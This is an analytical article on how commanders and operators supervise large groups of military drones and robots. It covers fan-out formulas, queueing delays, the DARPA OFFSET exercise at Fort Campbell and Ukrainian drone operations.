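# Command and control of large numbers of autonomous military systems

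## What is being commanded, and what counts as doing it well

Command and control is the authority, people, procedures and equipment by which a commander directs forces towards a mission. For most of military history those forces were people, or machines with people inside them. Armed forces now also field large numbers of uncrewed machines: aerial drones, ground vehicles and boats that scout, carry supplies, relay radio signals, evacuate the wounded and attack. The war between Russia and Ukraine has pushed this furthest. About 80,000 Ukrainian service members take part in drone operations in one way or another, according to the official statements cited in Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*

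Most of these machines still need a person to steer them, and factories can build drones faster than armies can train pilots. This has led to interest in letting a few people direct many machines at once. Doing so requires software as well as changes to training, radio networks and the way units work, and somebody must still be responsible for what the machines do.

### Two words for two jobs

The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrine manual *Command and Control* distinguishes command from control by the direction in which information travels. Command is the exercise of authority to decide what needs doing and direct others to do it. Control is feedback about what happened, which the commander uses to correct the next order. The Marine Corps rejects the older view that both run from the top down, because no commander in war can control a distant squad the way a chess player controls a pawn.

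In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann define control as all the structures and processes that a force sets up to get its work done and limit its risks, including standard procedures, rules of engagement, equipment, and even the chain of command. Feedback of the thermostat kind is only a small part of it. They define command as the "creative expression of human will" that the mission requires. Commanding means inventing a procedure, deciding when to start and stop it, and changing it when it no longer fits. Controlling means running the procedure, monitoring it, and adjusting it within limits already set. On this view, an officer who passes an order down the line unaltered is only controlling.

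This second version is probably more useful for machines. When a drone carries blood to a field hospital, software that holds its course in a crosswind, or switches to the second of two approved routes when the first is closed, is performing control. Deciding which hospital gets the blood first, or whether the flight is worth the risk, is command. Much of the control can therefore move into software while command stays with people. But the division isn't clean, because whoever approved the two routes and wrote the rule for switching between them did some of the commanding in advance. Pigeau and McCann also warn that control reduces flexibility, since any procedure rules out others that might have suited the situation better, as when a route planner that stores only two routes cannot find a third.

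Responsibility also separates the two. Marine Corps doctrine holds that authority and responsibility must be equal. An automated system with the power to act has authority but cannot accept responsibility, which Pigeau and McCann call dangerous command. The human commander meanwhile remains responsible for actions that he or she no longer decides, which they call ineffectual command. They also claim that only humans are inventive enough to command, which is easier to dispute now than it was in 2002. The argument about responsibility does not depend on that claim, because a court martial cannot try a drone, however inventive it is. This is why the commander usually decides what is to be achieved and answers for it, while the operator enters the orders and supervises the machines. In a small team one person may do both.

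### From steering to supervising

Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose its own actions within set limits, without step-by-step human input. It comes in degrees. With no autonomy, a pilot watches a video feed and steers by hand. With a little, the operator enters points on a map, then watches for trouble as an autopilot flies from one to the next. With more, the operator marks an area or states an objective, and software determines what each machine should do.

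Ukrainian troops already use a system of this last sort to carry supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on the map and the software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation, which jamming can disrupt. The operator sees them all on one screen, can switch between them with a click, and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the trip. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month, but it gave no starting figure and did not say whether the battalion also had more drones or crews that month.

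Those last minutes of manual flight show that autonomy describes individual functions more than whole machines, since the same drone can navigate alone and still need a person to set down its load. They also limit how many drones one operator can handle, because two drones that arrive together need the operator at the same time.

In *One Operator, Many Platforms*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Richard Drake describes the operator's job once software handles routine flying. The operator sets objectives and constraints, such as an order to circle and search an area or to inspect a particular track. The software navigates and keeps the machines out of one another's way. The operator approves the actions that need approval and gives the group new tasks when the situation changes. Drake concludes that armies should train these operators less as pilots and more as supervisors.

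Where the computing happens is separate from how much of it there is. Geopolitical Monitor distinguishes three arrangements for a group of drones: flight paths programmed in advance, centralised control from a ground station or a single lead drone, and distributed control, in which the drones share information and decide together what to do. If twelve drones are searching a valley for a missing walker under centralised control, one computer keeps the map of searched squares and assigns each drone its next square. This is simple, and only one map has to be kept correct, but if the computer or its radio fails, the drones stop receiving new squares. Under distributed control, every drone carries its own copy of the map and updates it whenever another drone comes within radio range. The search can then continue after the loss of any one machine, but the copies can disagree, two drones may search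 the same square, and keeping the copies alike uses radio time.

In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, Bates and Quick (2025) argue strongly for distributed control. They accept that central control is easier to scale up, but object that it gives an opponent a single point to attack. Bates runs a company that licenses distributed-systems software and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but the weakness they describe is real. Drones under distributed control can still have a human commander. Twelve drones can divide a valley among themselves while searching it on the orders of one named officer, and can stop when that officer calls off the search.

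### Why numbers make it hard

Even small drones need several people to operate them. Resilience Media reports that a team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, typically has three to six members: a pilot, a navigator, a technician and guards. Larger and older types need far more people. For some of them, Drake puts the number at 150 to 200 per machine, including maintenance crews.

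The number of teams needed depends on whether the drones fly one after another or all at once. Resilience Media gives a Ukrainian production goal of about 19,000 FPV drones a day. Most of these drones fly only once, so one team can use several in a day. Teams often report using 10 to 15 a day, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects*. At that rate, some 1,300 to 1,900 teams, or roughly 4,000 to 11,000 people on duty, could use up a day's production. More people are needed to allow for rest, casualties and slower units, and Resilience Media puts the total in the tens of thousands. Flying 100 drones at the same time, with one drone per team, takes 100 teams, or 300 to 600 people, no matter how many drones are in stock.

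Coordination gets harder faster than the number of machines grows. Drake points out that each added machine brings another video feed and another set of decisions. Any two drones in the same airspace could also collide or duplicate each other's work. Ten drones make 45 such pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Pilots who each see one camera picture and talk by radio cannot keep track of that many pairs.

Software that steers the drones will not remove most of the people. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch that specialises in drones, recruit for about two non-flying posts for every pilot, according to Kyiv Post. Inside Unmanned Systems lists 124 support staff for Russia's Rubicon drone units, not counting pilots, across signals, repair, medical, ordnance and transport. A claim that one person "controls" fifty drones may be true of the person at the screen, but it is a poor guide to the size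 of the unit.

### A salvo or a swarm

Writers on drones call almost any large group of them a swarm, but a stricter usage distinguishes a swarm from a salvo. A salvo is many machines sent at once on pre-planned routes, without coordinating with each other. A swarm is a group of machines that share information and redistribute tasks among themselves while carrying out a common mission. *Drone Swarms* (2026), by Artem Veselov for the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, makes much the same distinction. This suggests a practical test of removing one machine mid-mission. If the others pick up its unfinished task, the group may be a swarm, but if the task goes undone, it is not one.

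The word "may" is there because a central computer could also hand the task to another drone. Cutting the link to the ground station and then removing a second machine would tell the two cases apart.

As far as outsiders can tell, Russia's mass attacks on Ukraine fail the test for a swarm. They work by sheer quantity, combining missiles, decoys and Shaheds, which are one-way attack drones of Iranian design. *The New Salvo War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 157 coordinated waves since September 2022, with the average wave growing from about 100 weapons early in the war to nearly 300 by 2025. The drones generally follow assigned routes, and Veselov finds no public evidence that they redistribute the tasks of those that defenders shoot down. Some decoys may relay radio signals, which would be a step towards a swarm but would not by itself make the salvo one.

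Drone light shows look like swarms but are not, because each drone follows its part of a script. A show can put a thousand or more drones into precise moving patterns, but if one drops out, the others carry on with their parts and leave a gap. Bates and Quick therefore do not count light shows as swarms. They also exclude groups that follow a lead drone and groups of a hundred under one operator.

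Operation Spiderweb is hard to classify as either a swarm or a mass launch. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 FPV drones, positioned in advance deep inside Russia, to strike long-range bomber bases thousands of kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Ukraine's security service claimed hits on 41 aircraft; conservative counts put the figure at a dozen or more. Operators in Ukraine flew the drones by remote control, and if the signal lagged or failed, onboard software took over and steered towards an aircraft it had been trained to recognise. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* treats the ability to find a target without continuous human steering as the threshold between a swarm and a mass launch.

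That seems to be the wrong threshold. A drone that finishes its own task after losing its pilot is autonomous, but it has not taken over another drone's task, and a hundred such drones are a hundred separate machines. The drones in this operation were not quite a salvo either, since pilots were flying them. The coordination was in the plan. People spent eighteen months working on smuggling, positioning and timing, and did nearly all of that work before the first take-off. Militarnyi reads the operation the same way. It shows that a force can be highly coordinated without any coordination between its machines.

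Whether true swarms exist yet depends on how strictly one defines the term. Bates and Quick had seen none anywhere by August 2025. A year later Veselov credited software from the company Swarmer with elements of swarm behaviour, including a response to losses, in groups that were still small. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* is less strict. It argues that waiting for full collective autonomy means passing up near-term gains, because a salvo under one operator can already have some automatic reactions built in. That is a fair point for a commander with an immediate task, but the distinction still matters for predicting what a group will do when it starts to lose machines.

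### What "better" could mean

According to the Marine Corps manual, one can measure command and control only in relation to the enemy, because war is a contest. Delivering every load across a quiet training area is rather weak evidence that a group of drones can deliver under jamming. At least six quantities are still worth measuring.

| Measure | What to count | What the number can hide |
|---|---|---|
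| Machines per person | Machines working at once, divided by the people who keep them working | Repair and launch crews, if only operators count |
| Delay from information to action | Time from a new report or order until a machine acts on it | Quick reactions to false reports |
| Mission results | Area searched, loads delivered, hours of watch kept | How hard the opponent was trying |
| Wrongful or mistaken actions | Loads dropped in the wrong place, harm to people whom nobody should have harmed | Errors that nobody noticed |
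| Performance after losses | Share of the result that remains when machines or radio links fail | Kinds of failure that the test left out |
| Time to field a change | Days from a reported problem to altered machines across the fleet | New faults that arrive with the change |

Drake recommends that buyers look at operator workload, how fast a group can take on a new task, and how fast new machines can join the same system. These correspond roughly to the first, second and last rows. The list omits mistakes and losses, so a buyer who relied on it alone could end up with a fleet that has few operators and responds quickly but often makes mistakes.

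With six measures, usually no single fleet is best. One fleet is clearly better than another if it does at least as well on all six and better on one. Otherwise somebody has to decide how many late deliveries are as bad as one misplaced delivery, or set a limit and improve the rest within it. For example, they could ask for as many deliveries a day as possible with no more than one in a thousand going to the wrong place. In Pigeau and McCann's terms, choosing that limit is command, and finding the best schedule under it is control, which software can do.

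Improving one measure can also worsen another. Drake cites two RUSI analysts, Justin Bronk and Jack Watling, who wrote in 2024 that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to stay effective. Drake adds that each update means more training and a heavier mental load for operators. Suppose an operator can supervise four supply drones, but only two in the first week after an update, while learning the new controls. With an update every twelve weeks, the average is about 3.8 drones per operator. With one every two weeks, it falls to 3. The unit updates its drones six times as often, but each operator supervises about a fifth fewer of them. The commander may well accept that reduction if jamming is bringing down most of the drones that carry last month's radio.

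## How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is researchers' term for the number of machines that one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. A battalion that buys forty supply drones, for example, needs an estimate of it to decide how many operators to train. One way to estimate fan-out is to measure how much attention each machine needs and calculate how many would fill a person's time. Another is to put one person in charge of a great many machines and observe how well that person copes. Published estimates range from about eight machines to 174. Much of that gap comes from differences in whether the person directs the machines individually or in groups, and in how many other people are helping.

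### The fan-out formula

The formula uses two measurements. Interaction time is how long a machine needs a person's attention, and neglect time is how long it can then work acceptably without it. Suppose that an operator takes 20 seconds to give a search drone a new area, and that the drone then searches for 300 seconds before it needs another. During those 300 seconds the operator can give areas to 300 ÷ 20 = 15 other drones. With the first drone, that makes 16:

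Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 300 ÷ 20 + 1 = 16

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) traces the measure to a 2003 paper by Olsen and Goodrich. Another version divides the cycle, from the start of one interaction to the start of the next, by the interaction time. This gives the same answer here because the cycle is 320 seconds.

*FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising drones on inspection flights, uses this version with times from three pilot studies. On average, a drone needed its pilot every 263 seconds. Half of these interventions were take-offs after charging, which took about 5 seconds of the pilot's attention. In the rest, the pilot either replanned a route (about 51 seconds) or flew the drone by hand after a collision warning or a loss of satellite navigation (about 38 seconds). The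 average intervention took between 22 and 28 seconds, depending on the mix of those two. This implies that one pilot could supervise between 9 and 12 drones.

Experiments in which people direct robots one at a time give similar numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a test by Olsen and Wood in which users assigned goals to simulated search robots. Adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit. Taranta and colleagues cite later work that puts the limit at eight to twelve. They also cite a finding that people cannot supervise more than a few drones without software to plan paths and avoid obstacles.

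The weak point in the definition is the word "acceptably". A drone hovering after it has finished its area does no harm, but it isn't searching either. If the commander tolerates a minute of hovering, the neglect time rises to 360 seconds and the fan-out to 19, although neither the drone nor the operator has improved. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) similarly argues that older models mix up what the robot can do with how the human behaves, and that their predictions tend to be too optimistic.

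### Waiting for the operator

Sixteen drones at 20 seconds each would fill all 320 seconds of the cycle, so the operator would never have a spare moment. That works only if the drones need help in strict rotation. In practice two drones will sometimes finish together, and one of them has to wait. To see how much this matters, suppose that the drones search for 300 seconds on average and the instructions take 20 seconds on average, but that both times vary at random (technically, that they follow exponential distributions). Standard queueing theory then gives these averages:

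| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Wait before the operator is free | Drones searching at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37% | 8 seconds | 5.5 |
| 10 | 59% | 19 seconds | 8.8 |
| 16 | 86% | 54 seconds | 12.8 |
| 20 | 95% | 99 seconds | 14.3 |

With 16 drones, only about 13 are searching at any moment, and adding four more raises that number by only one and a half. No more than 15 can be searching on average, however many are in the air, because the operator can give only 15 instructions in 300 seconds. One would expect this limit to produce a plateau like the one Olsen and Wood found, though theirs came at a lower number.

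Whether 16 drones are too many for one person depends on what happens to a machine while it waits for attention. A ground robot can park and lose only time, but a small quadcopter drains its battery while it hovers and may have to return home before the operator gets to it.

Machines may have to wait for help even when their supervisor's average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from tests of a single laboratory robot, that a person helping ten such robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the job. It cautions that these averages don't limit how many robots could call for help at once. At 30.8%, if the robots run into trouble independently, a robot that needs help would find another already needing it about a quarter of the time.

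Queues are only one reason a drone waits. An operator may be free but not notice that a drone has stopped, because it is off the edge of the screen or its warning looks like several others. Once the operator notices, they still have to recall where the drone was and what it was meant to be doing, which takes longer if they have been working on something else. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) distinguishes between the time a drone spends in a queue, the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation, and the time needed to understand and fix the problem.

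Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, brought waiting into the formula by adding it to the denominator. If each drone in the example waits 40 seconds in all, the fan-out falls from 16 to 6:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 300 ÷ (20 + 40) + 1 = 6

In one simulation of identical, independent drones, including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could supervise by up to 67%. The main source of delay was loss of situation awareness, meaning the operator no longer had an accurate picture of what was going on. Letting the software act on its own unless the operator stepped in should have removed most of the queueing, but capacity was still 36% lower than predicted by the formula that left out waiting.

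This version is better but still rough. It counts every second a drone waits as a second of the operator's time. That is fair while the operator is reorienting to that drone, but not while the drone is in the queue, because the operator is then helping another one. The length of the queue also depends on the number of drones, which is what the formula is meant to find. In the table, with six drones, each waits an average of only 8 seconds for the operator to become free. If the total wait is really 40 seconds, the other 32 must come from the operator noticing late and reorienting. That fits what Cummings and Mitchell found, and it suggests that a display that makes a stopped drone obvious may raise fan-out more than a faster way to enter orders.

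### Orders to groups

One person can still direct a hundred machines, because a single order can go to a whole group. Suppose an operator divides 100 search drones into five groups of 20, and every 300 seconds each group needs an order that takes 20 seconds to give. The orders take 100 of every 300 seconds, a third of the operator's time, and would take no longer if each group had 40 drones.

Taranta and colleagues describe the difference by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If each robot works independently and needs its own orders, effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. If the robots can coordinate only through the operator, effort grows faster. In their example, a person steering two robots that push on the corners of the same box has to keep switching between them to hold it straight. If software coordinates the robots and one order covers the group,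 effort may hardly grow.

However, the operator still has to deal with failures one machine at a time. Suppose a stuck drone needs 40 seconds of individual help. If each of 100 drones gets stuck once in ten hours of flying, the operator gets ten calls an hour. These take 400 seconds, or 11% of the operator's time, and even with the group orders the operator is busy for less than half the hour. If each drone gets stuck once an hour, the 100 calls take 4,000 seconds, which is more than the 3,600 in an hour, before counting any group orders.

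Commanding machines in groups therefore avoids the limit set by the fan-out formula only while the machines rarely fail or the operator can ignore the ones that do. A cheap drone that lands by itself when something goes wrong takes none of the operator's time, provided the commander accepts the loss and nobody needs what it was carrying.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

In November 2021, the US military research agency DARPA tested group command outdoors in a field exercise at Fort Campbell, an Army base. The exercise concluded DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. The site was a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. Printed markers represented hostile fighters, bombs, civilians and clues, and some had Bluetooth beacons that could disable a robot that came too close. Two teams, one led by Raytheon BBN and the other from Northrop Grumman, each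 brought a swarm of small aerial drones and wheeled robots. The largest earlier effort that Taranta and colleagues mention had two people controlling 50 aircraft.

On the Raytheon-led team, two people took turns as swarm commander. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, looked down on a model of the town, and ordered tactics, which are stored group behaviours such as surveying a building. Software picked suitable robots for each tactic, and the robots found their own routes. Another team member often told the commander which plans and tactics to issue, which made much of the job that of an operator.

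In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" Their evidence is mostly about workload, the demand that a task places on a person's attention, senses and body. During twelve shifts, software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. On a scale from 0 to 100, they counted 60 or above as overload. The commander was overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about half an hour out of nearly 17 hours. They give the share as 3.2%, though it is closer to 3.1%.

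Yet according to the abstract of the same paper, the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently". The two statements are compatible because the overload came in short bursts, spread over eight of the twelve shifts. The bursts also clustered. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the commander launched as much of the swarm as possible at once, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in overload. Many robots had blocked one another near the launch area. A commander would normally wait for them to resolve this on their own, but this one began giving new orders early so that the visitors would see the swarm spread out over the town.

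The following day is better evidence about what overloads people. The number of machines seems to have mattered much less than whether they were carrying out their orders. The radio network kept failing, and the longest overload of the exercise, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came while the commander was trying to send orders to a system that was not responding properly. The swarm then had 30 simulated vehicles. Less than half an hour later, with the system working, the same commander was running more than 100 of them, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. Later in the shift the team switched back to real robots in gusty wind, and some of the older drones began falling out of the sky. The commander could not recall the rest until position reports resumed, and workload rose again.

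The commanders' own accounts agree with this. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose the robots and the commander had to pick each one by hand. In an early shift that mixed real and simulated drones, the software assigned both kinds without distinguishing between them, and a wrong choice could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. The other commander did not feel overloaded to the point of performing worse, but both said that talking to people outside the headset took effort.

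The number of robots one commander directed is less clear than the paper's title suggests. On the day visitors came, 74 real robots took part in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. Later in the shift the team added simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different machines. At least 12 of those must have been simulated, since only 91 real ones were there. Among the shifts with workload data, every total above 100 under a single commander includes simulated vehicles. These were easier to supervise than real ones because they never blocked one another and always carried out their orders.

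The 3.1% overload figure should also be treated with caution. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues did not measure visual workload, which is probably a large part of a job done in virtual reality. Instead they used an average from a model of a person supervising one aircraft, which would hide any visual overload. The noise meter also kept failing. Stress raised the commanders' heart rates and seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort, which would raise the overload figure. Both commanders had helped to build the system and used it for three to eight hours a week, so a newly trained soldier would probably find it harder.

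On the last day the two commanders shared one swarm, with 140 real robots in the launch area, and divided their part of the town between them. The team measured one commander's workload, which stayed in the normal range throughout, and that commander said sharing had made the job easier. The other reported a higher workload, partly because they had to mention any action that might conflict with the first commander's and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary.

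By the end of the exercise, according to Taranta and colleagues, one operator on the Northrop Grumman team was controlling even more robots at once with a laptop and a mouse, 174 in total, with 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator typically began by drawing search areas and routes on a map and using nine tactics to send out every available robot.

That operator had a good deal of help. A separate commander decided what the swarm should do, a health engineer watched the network and diagnosed faulty robots, and a field operations officer ran the launch area with eight or nine staff. An engineer from the company that supplied the radios also assisted. The operator had 174 robots, but there were only about 13 robots for each person who kept them working. Some of the field staff were there for safety, and Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer such staff as the machines improve.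 But they also write that each role matched the responsibility one person could handle without overload. If so, also giving the operator the commander's or the health engineer's job would have overloaded them, even in an exercise.

The tasks the 174 robots performed also matter. The ground robots could not fix their own positions accurately enough to enter buildings reliably, so the team mainly took part in the opening phase, deploying the swarm and scouting. More than half of the machines were ground robots, which can stop safely when nobody is attending to them. When hardware failed or the automation fell short, the operator could not give the swarm new work and robots stood idle, the same waiting problem on a larger scale. The team did not measure the operator's workload, so its result shows that one person could keep the swarm going but not how close that person came to the limit.

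Neither team faced a live enemy. Printed markers stood in for hostile fighters and were chosen because cameras could recognise them easily, so the operators rarely had to judge a doubtful sighting. Adams and colleagues accept that real sensors would make more mistakes and might add to the workload. The Raytheon-led team's network broke down often, but no enemy was deliberately jamming it or adapting to the team's actions. Nobody in either team had to decide whether to kill a person, and the time needed to approve force would add to what the two teams counted.

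### When the number changes

A swarm often changes size as batteries run down and machines break or return to service. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a screen. One drone vanished partway through each clip. Afterwards, viewers reported its colour and rated their workload from one to seven.

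Sixteen of the participants watched clips showing between 4 and 20 drones, and the number either stayed the same from one clip to the next or changed by two. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change, but the workload ratings did. Compared with seeing the same number twice in a row, people generally rated the workload the same or lower after a small increase, and the same or higher after a small decrease. Ten drones, for example, tended to feel like more work to someone who had just watched twelve than to someone who had just watched eight. Hunt and colleagues call the extra load after a decrease "workload residue".

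The other eighteen participants saw between 8 and 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. Changes of four produced a similar pattern to changes of two. With changes of eight or more, the effect on workload faded, and accuracy was instead worse after an increase and better after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues suspect that a large enough change makes people start afresh, and several participants did describe sudden increases as stressful or surprising.

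Workload ratings may have stayed high after the number of machines fell because people who rate their workload every few seconds start from their last answer and adjust it too little. This would produce the same pattern after small changes even if the effort itself had dropped at once. Some participants also said they felt relieved when the number fell, which is hard to reconcile with their ratings. The effects were modest.

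The resulting advice is to add machines a few at a time and, where possible, remove them in one large step. Adding drones gradually is easy enough at launch, but removing them in one step is harder because an operator who is losing drones to faults or to the enemy doesn't choose how many go at once. If the lingering workload effect is real, an operator who loses ten drones one by one may go on feeling the load of the original number for a while, so a commander should not assume that each loss frees some of the operator's attention.

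The experiment by Hunt and colleagues is better evidence about how many drones a person can watch than about how many a person can supervise. Participants didn't control any drones. They watched short clips and looked for a missing dot, which represented a lost drone and was only a way to measure how many things a person can keep track of. Software can usually report a lost drone without anyone having to spot it. Hunt and colleagues say that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, neither of which the experiment included.

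### Ratios in combat

Reports from Ukraine in 2026 describe far fewer machines per operator than at Fort Campbell. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine does not say how many supply drones fly as a group under one operator, but the operator has to fly each one manually at the end of its trip, which limits deliveries. If each delivery takes three minutes of manual flying, one operator can complete at most 20 an hour, however many drones the software can route. Staggered take-offs should help keep the drones from all arriving together.

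*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, has route-planning software that lets one pilot handle up to five of them. Large raids previously needed a pilot for every drone. One pilot can now handle several because each drone flies for more than 25 minutes in each direction without the pilot's attention, and the pilot connects to it for only a few minutes in between.

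The simple formula would allow more than five. A supply drone with similar flight times, which flies alone for 50 minutes and needs four minutes of manual control, has a fan-out of 50 ÷ 4 + 1, or about 13. That figure assumes the drones arrive evenly spaced. If five reach the same village together, the last has to circle for 16 minutes before the operator gets to it, and it may not have enough battery. Bunching and caution about losing an expensive machine are two likely reasons why practical ratios stay below calculated ones.

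One person can more easily supervise several drones if their job is observation. Sine Engineering, which sells navigation modules for drones, told Mukhina that a small drone fitted with one can fly to an observation point, work there for 30 to 40 minutes and come back while the operator only turns the camera, so one person can run several. The company's chief executive puts reconnaissance at 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy. The claim about supervision comes from a supplier, but it fits the arithmetic, since a drone watching a road from a fixed point has a long neglect time and loses little if the operator looks a minute late. The operator may still miss what the camera shows, and several live pictures could soon be too many for one person to watch.

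Militarnyi mentions groups of three, eight or twenty-five drones that coordinate among themselves in combat. It gives no source for these numbers, which describe the size of the group, not how many machines each person supervises. A group of twenty-five might have one operator with a launch crew, or several operators, so that figure is not directly comparable to Lasar's five.

Manufacturers' announcements are often vaguer. The Israeli drone maker Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. TWZ's *U.S. Military's LUCAS Kamikaze Drone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* (2026) reported in May that the US software company Shield AI planned a demonstration for autumn 2026 in which one operator would direct a swarm of LUCAS one-way attack drones. Without the number of aircraft,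 the number of support staff and how often the drones needed individual help, neither account is much use for planning a unit.

Whether one person can direct thousands of drones depends heavily on how often each drone needs help. Suppose again that a drone in trouble needs 40 seconds of attention, and that the operator can spare a tenth of each hour, or 360 seconds, which is enough for nine calls. With 1,000 drones in the air, each could then need help only once in about 111 hours of flying. If a flight lasts 20 minutes, that is one call in more than 300 flights. With 5,000 drones, it is one in more than 1,600. If drones need help more often than that, software has to handle the additional failures, or the commander has to accept losing those drones.

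## How a commander's order becomes machine tasks

For one order to cover a hundred drones, software must turn it into a route for each drone. Suppose a river has flooded a town and a commander needs to know which streets are open to supply lorries. The commander tells the drone operator, "Survey this district, stay out of that zone, report within twenty minutes." An experienced pilot would fill in what the order leaves out, such as how high to fly and how closely to inspect each street. Software has to get those details from the operator or from stored defaults, or guess them.

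### From the order to the report

Someone should decide early which parts of the order can be relaxed. The zone restricts the drones throughout the flight, while the deadline applies only once. If the drones can't cover the whole district in time, they can report late or report on only part of it. The order doesn't specify which to do, and it doesn't state its purpose. An operator who knows about the lorries would probably send a partial report on time, covering the main roads.

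The operator then picks a tactic. In RISE, the system that the Northrop Grumman team took to Fort Campbell, the natural choice would be "overhead scan". Taranta and colleagues describe three layers of software, with tactics at the top. Overhead scan splits an area into smaller regions and creates a "move-to" command for each. Move-to is a primitive, a behaviour of a single robot. It relies on algorithms that find the robot's position, plan its path and avoid obstacles. The operator normally works only with the tactics.

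The overhead scan task needs an area, an altitude, a minimum spacing between the points on each route, and a number of drones. The operator draws the area. The software sets the altitude automatically and defaults to a spacing of ten metres and five drones. An operator in a hurry will accept these settings, so whoever wrote the defaults has decided how closely the drones scan the streets.

The next step is to check that the order is possible. RISE verifies that the data are valid and returns any errors to the operator's screen, but working out whether five drones can finish in time takes some arithmetic. Suppose the district covers 2 square kilometres and the zone removes 0.2, leaving 1.8 to film. A drone that flies at 10 metres a second and films a strip 50 metres wide covers 0.03 square kilometres a minute. If the flight out takes four minutes and compiling the report takes two, 14 minutes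 remain for filming, enough for each drone to cover 0.42 square kilometres. Five drones could cover 2.1 square kilometres, which is more than enough. Four could cover only 1.68, or 93% of the required area, and time spent turning at the end of each strip would reduce that further.

The operator should see this margin as well as the routes when confirming the order. A message such as "Finishes at minute 18 with five drones, misses the deadline with four" helps the operator decide, for example, whether to send a sixth. If the system only asks for approval of the plan, the operator is more likely to approve it without thinking.

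Once the operator confirms, the software divides the tactic into jobs, assigns them to particular drones and sends them. Some drones may not receive their jobs. If RISE receives none of a robot's regular status messages for seven seconds, it treats the robot as out of contact and changes its colour on the map.

The operator receives reports on both the order and the district. In RISE, the tactic's icon is black while it waits, blue while robots are working on it, green after success and red after failure. The map shows unfilmed ground in dark brown and freshly filmed ground in full colour, which fades to magenta over twenty minutes. The operator needs both displays because the icon could be green at minute 18 even though the pictures of some streets were 14 minutes old, and a rising flood might have closed those streets since.

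### Stored tactics and sketches

To call up the overhead scan tactic in RISE, the operator draws a circle on the map. A right-pointing arrow means follow a route, and a downward arrow means land somewhere safe. The tactic's icon appears where the operator drew the symbol, and clicking it opens a window for changing the parameters and issuing the order. With two stored examples of each symbol, the recognition software identified about 95% of drawings correctly, including those by people whose handwriting it had not learned from.

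The operator's opening plan for the whole swarm at Fort Campbell needed only nine tactics and 14 sketched parameters. If each of those 23 items takes one symbol, and the software misreads one symbol in twenty, the operator would have to correct about one per plan. That is tolerable because the wrong icon appears on the map before any robot moves.

Some of the speed comes from letting the software infer what the operator meant. Overhead scan acts on the search area nearest its icon, so the operator doesn't have to draw a line between them. But if two search areas lie side by side and the icon lands slightly nearer the wrong one, the drones will survey the wrong area, and the software won't show an error because the order is valid. Taranta and colleagues reduce the risk by giving different kinds of area their own symbols and colours, but this doesn't help when both are search areas.

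Operators can also link tactics into a chain. By default, a tactic starts only after every tactic before it has succeeded, and it fails if any of them fails. Suppose the operator links the survey to a closer look at a damaged bridge. If the survey fails because one corner of the district is out of reach, the drones never inspect the bridge, which is probably not what the operator intended. RISE has connectors for such cases. A "not" connector starts the next tactic when the previous one fails, an "or" connector starts it when any one of several succeeds, and an "and" connector starts it only when all of them succeed. These connectors make a plan more precise, but the operator has to work out its logic in advance, as a programmer would.

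The main limit is which tactics the library contains. An engineer can add a tactic quickly, because RISE sends its description to every operator's screen and makes it available at once. But until someone writes a "find a route for lorries" tactic, the operator has to build it from surveys and routes. Pigeau and McCann warned about this loss of flexibility.

CCAST, the Raytheon-led team's system, also divides the work into tactics, primitives and algorithms. Its commander gave orders by pointing and clicking in the headset, while the RISE operator drew them. The results from Fort Campbell can't show which method was faster, because the two teams also had different robots, tactics and amounts of help.

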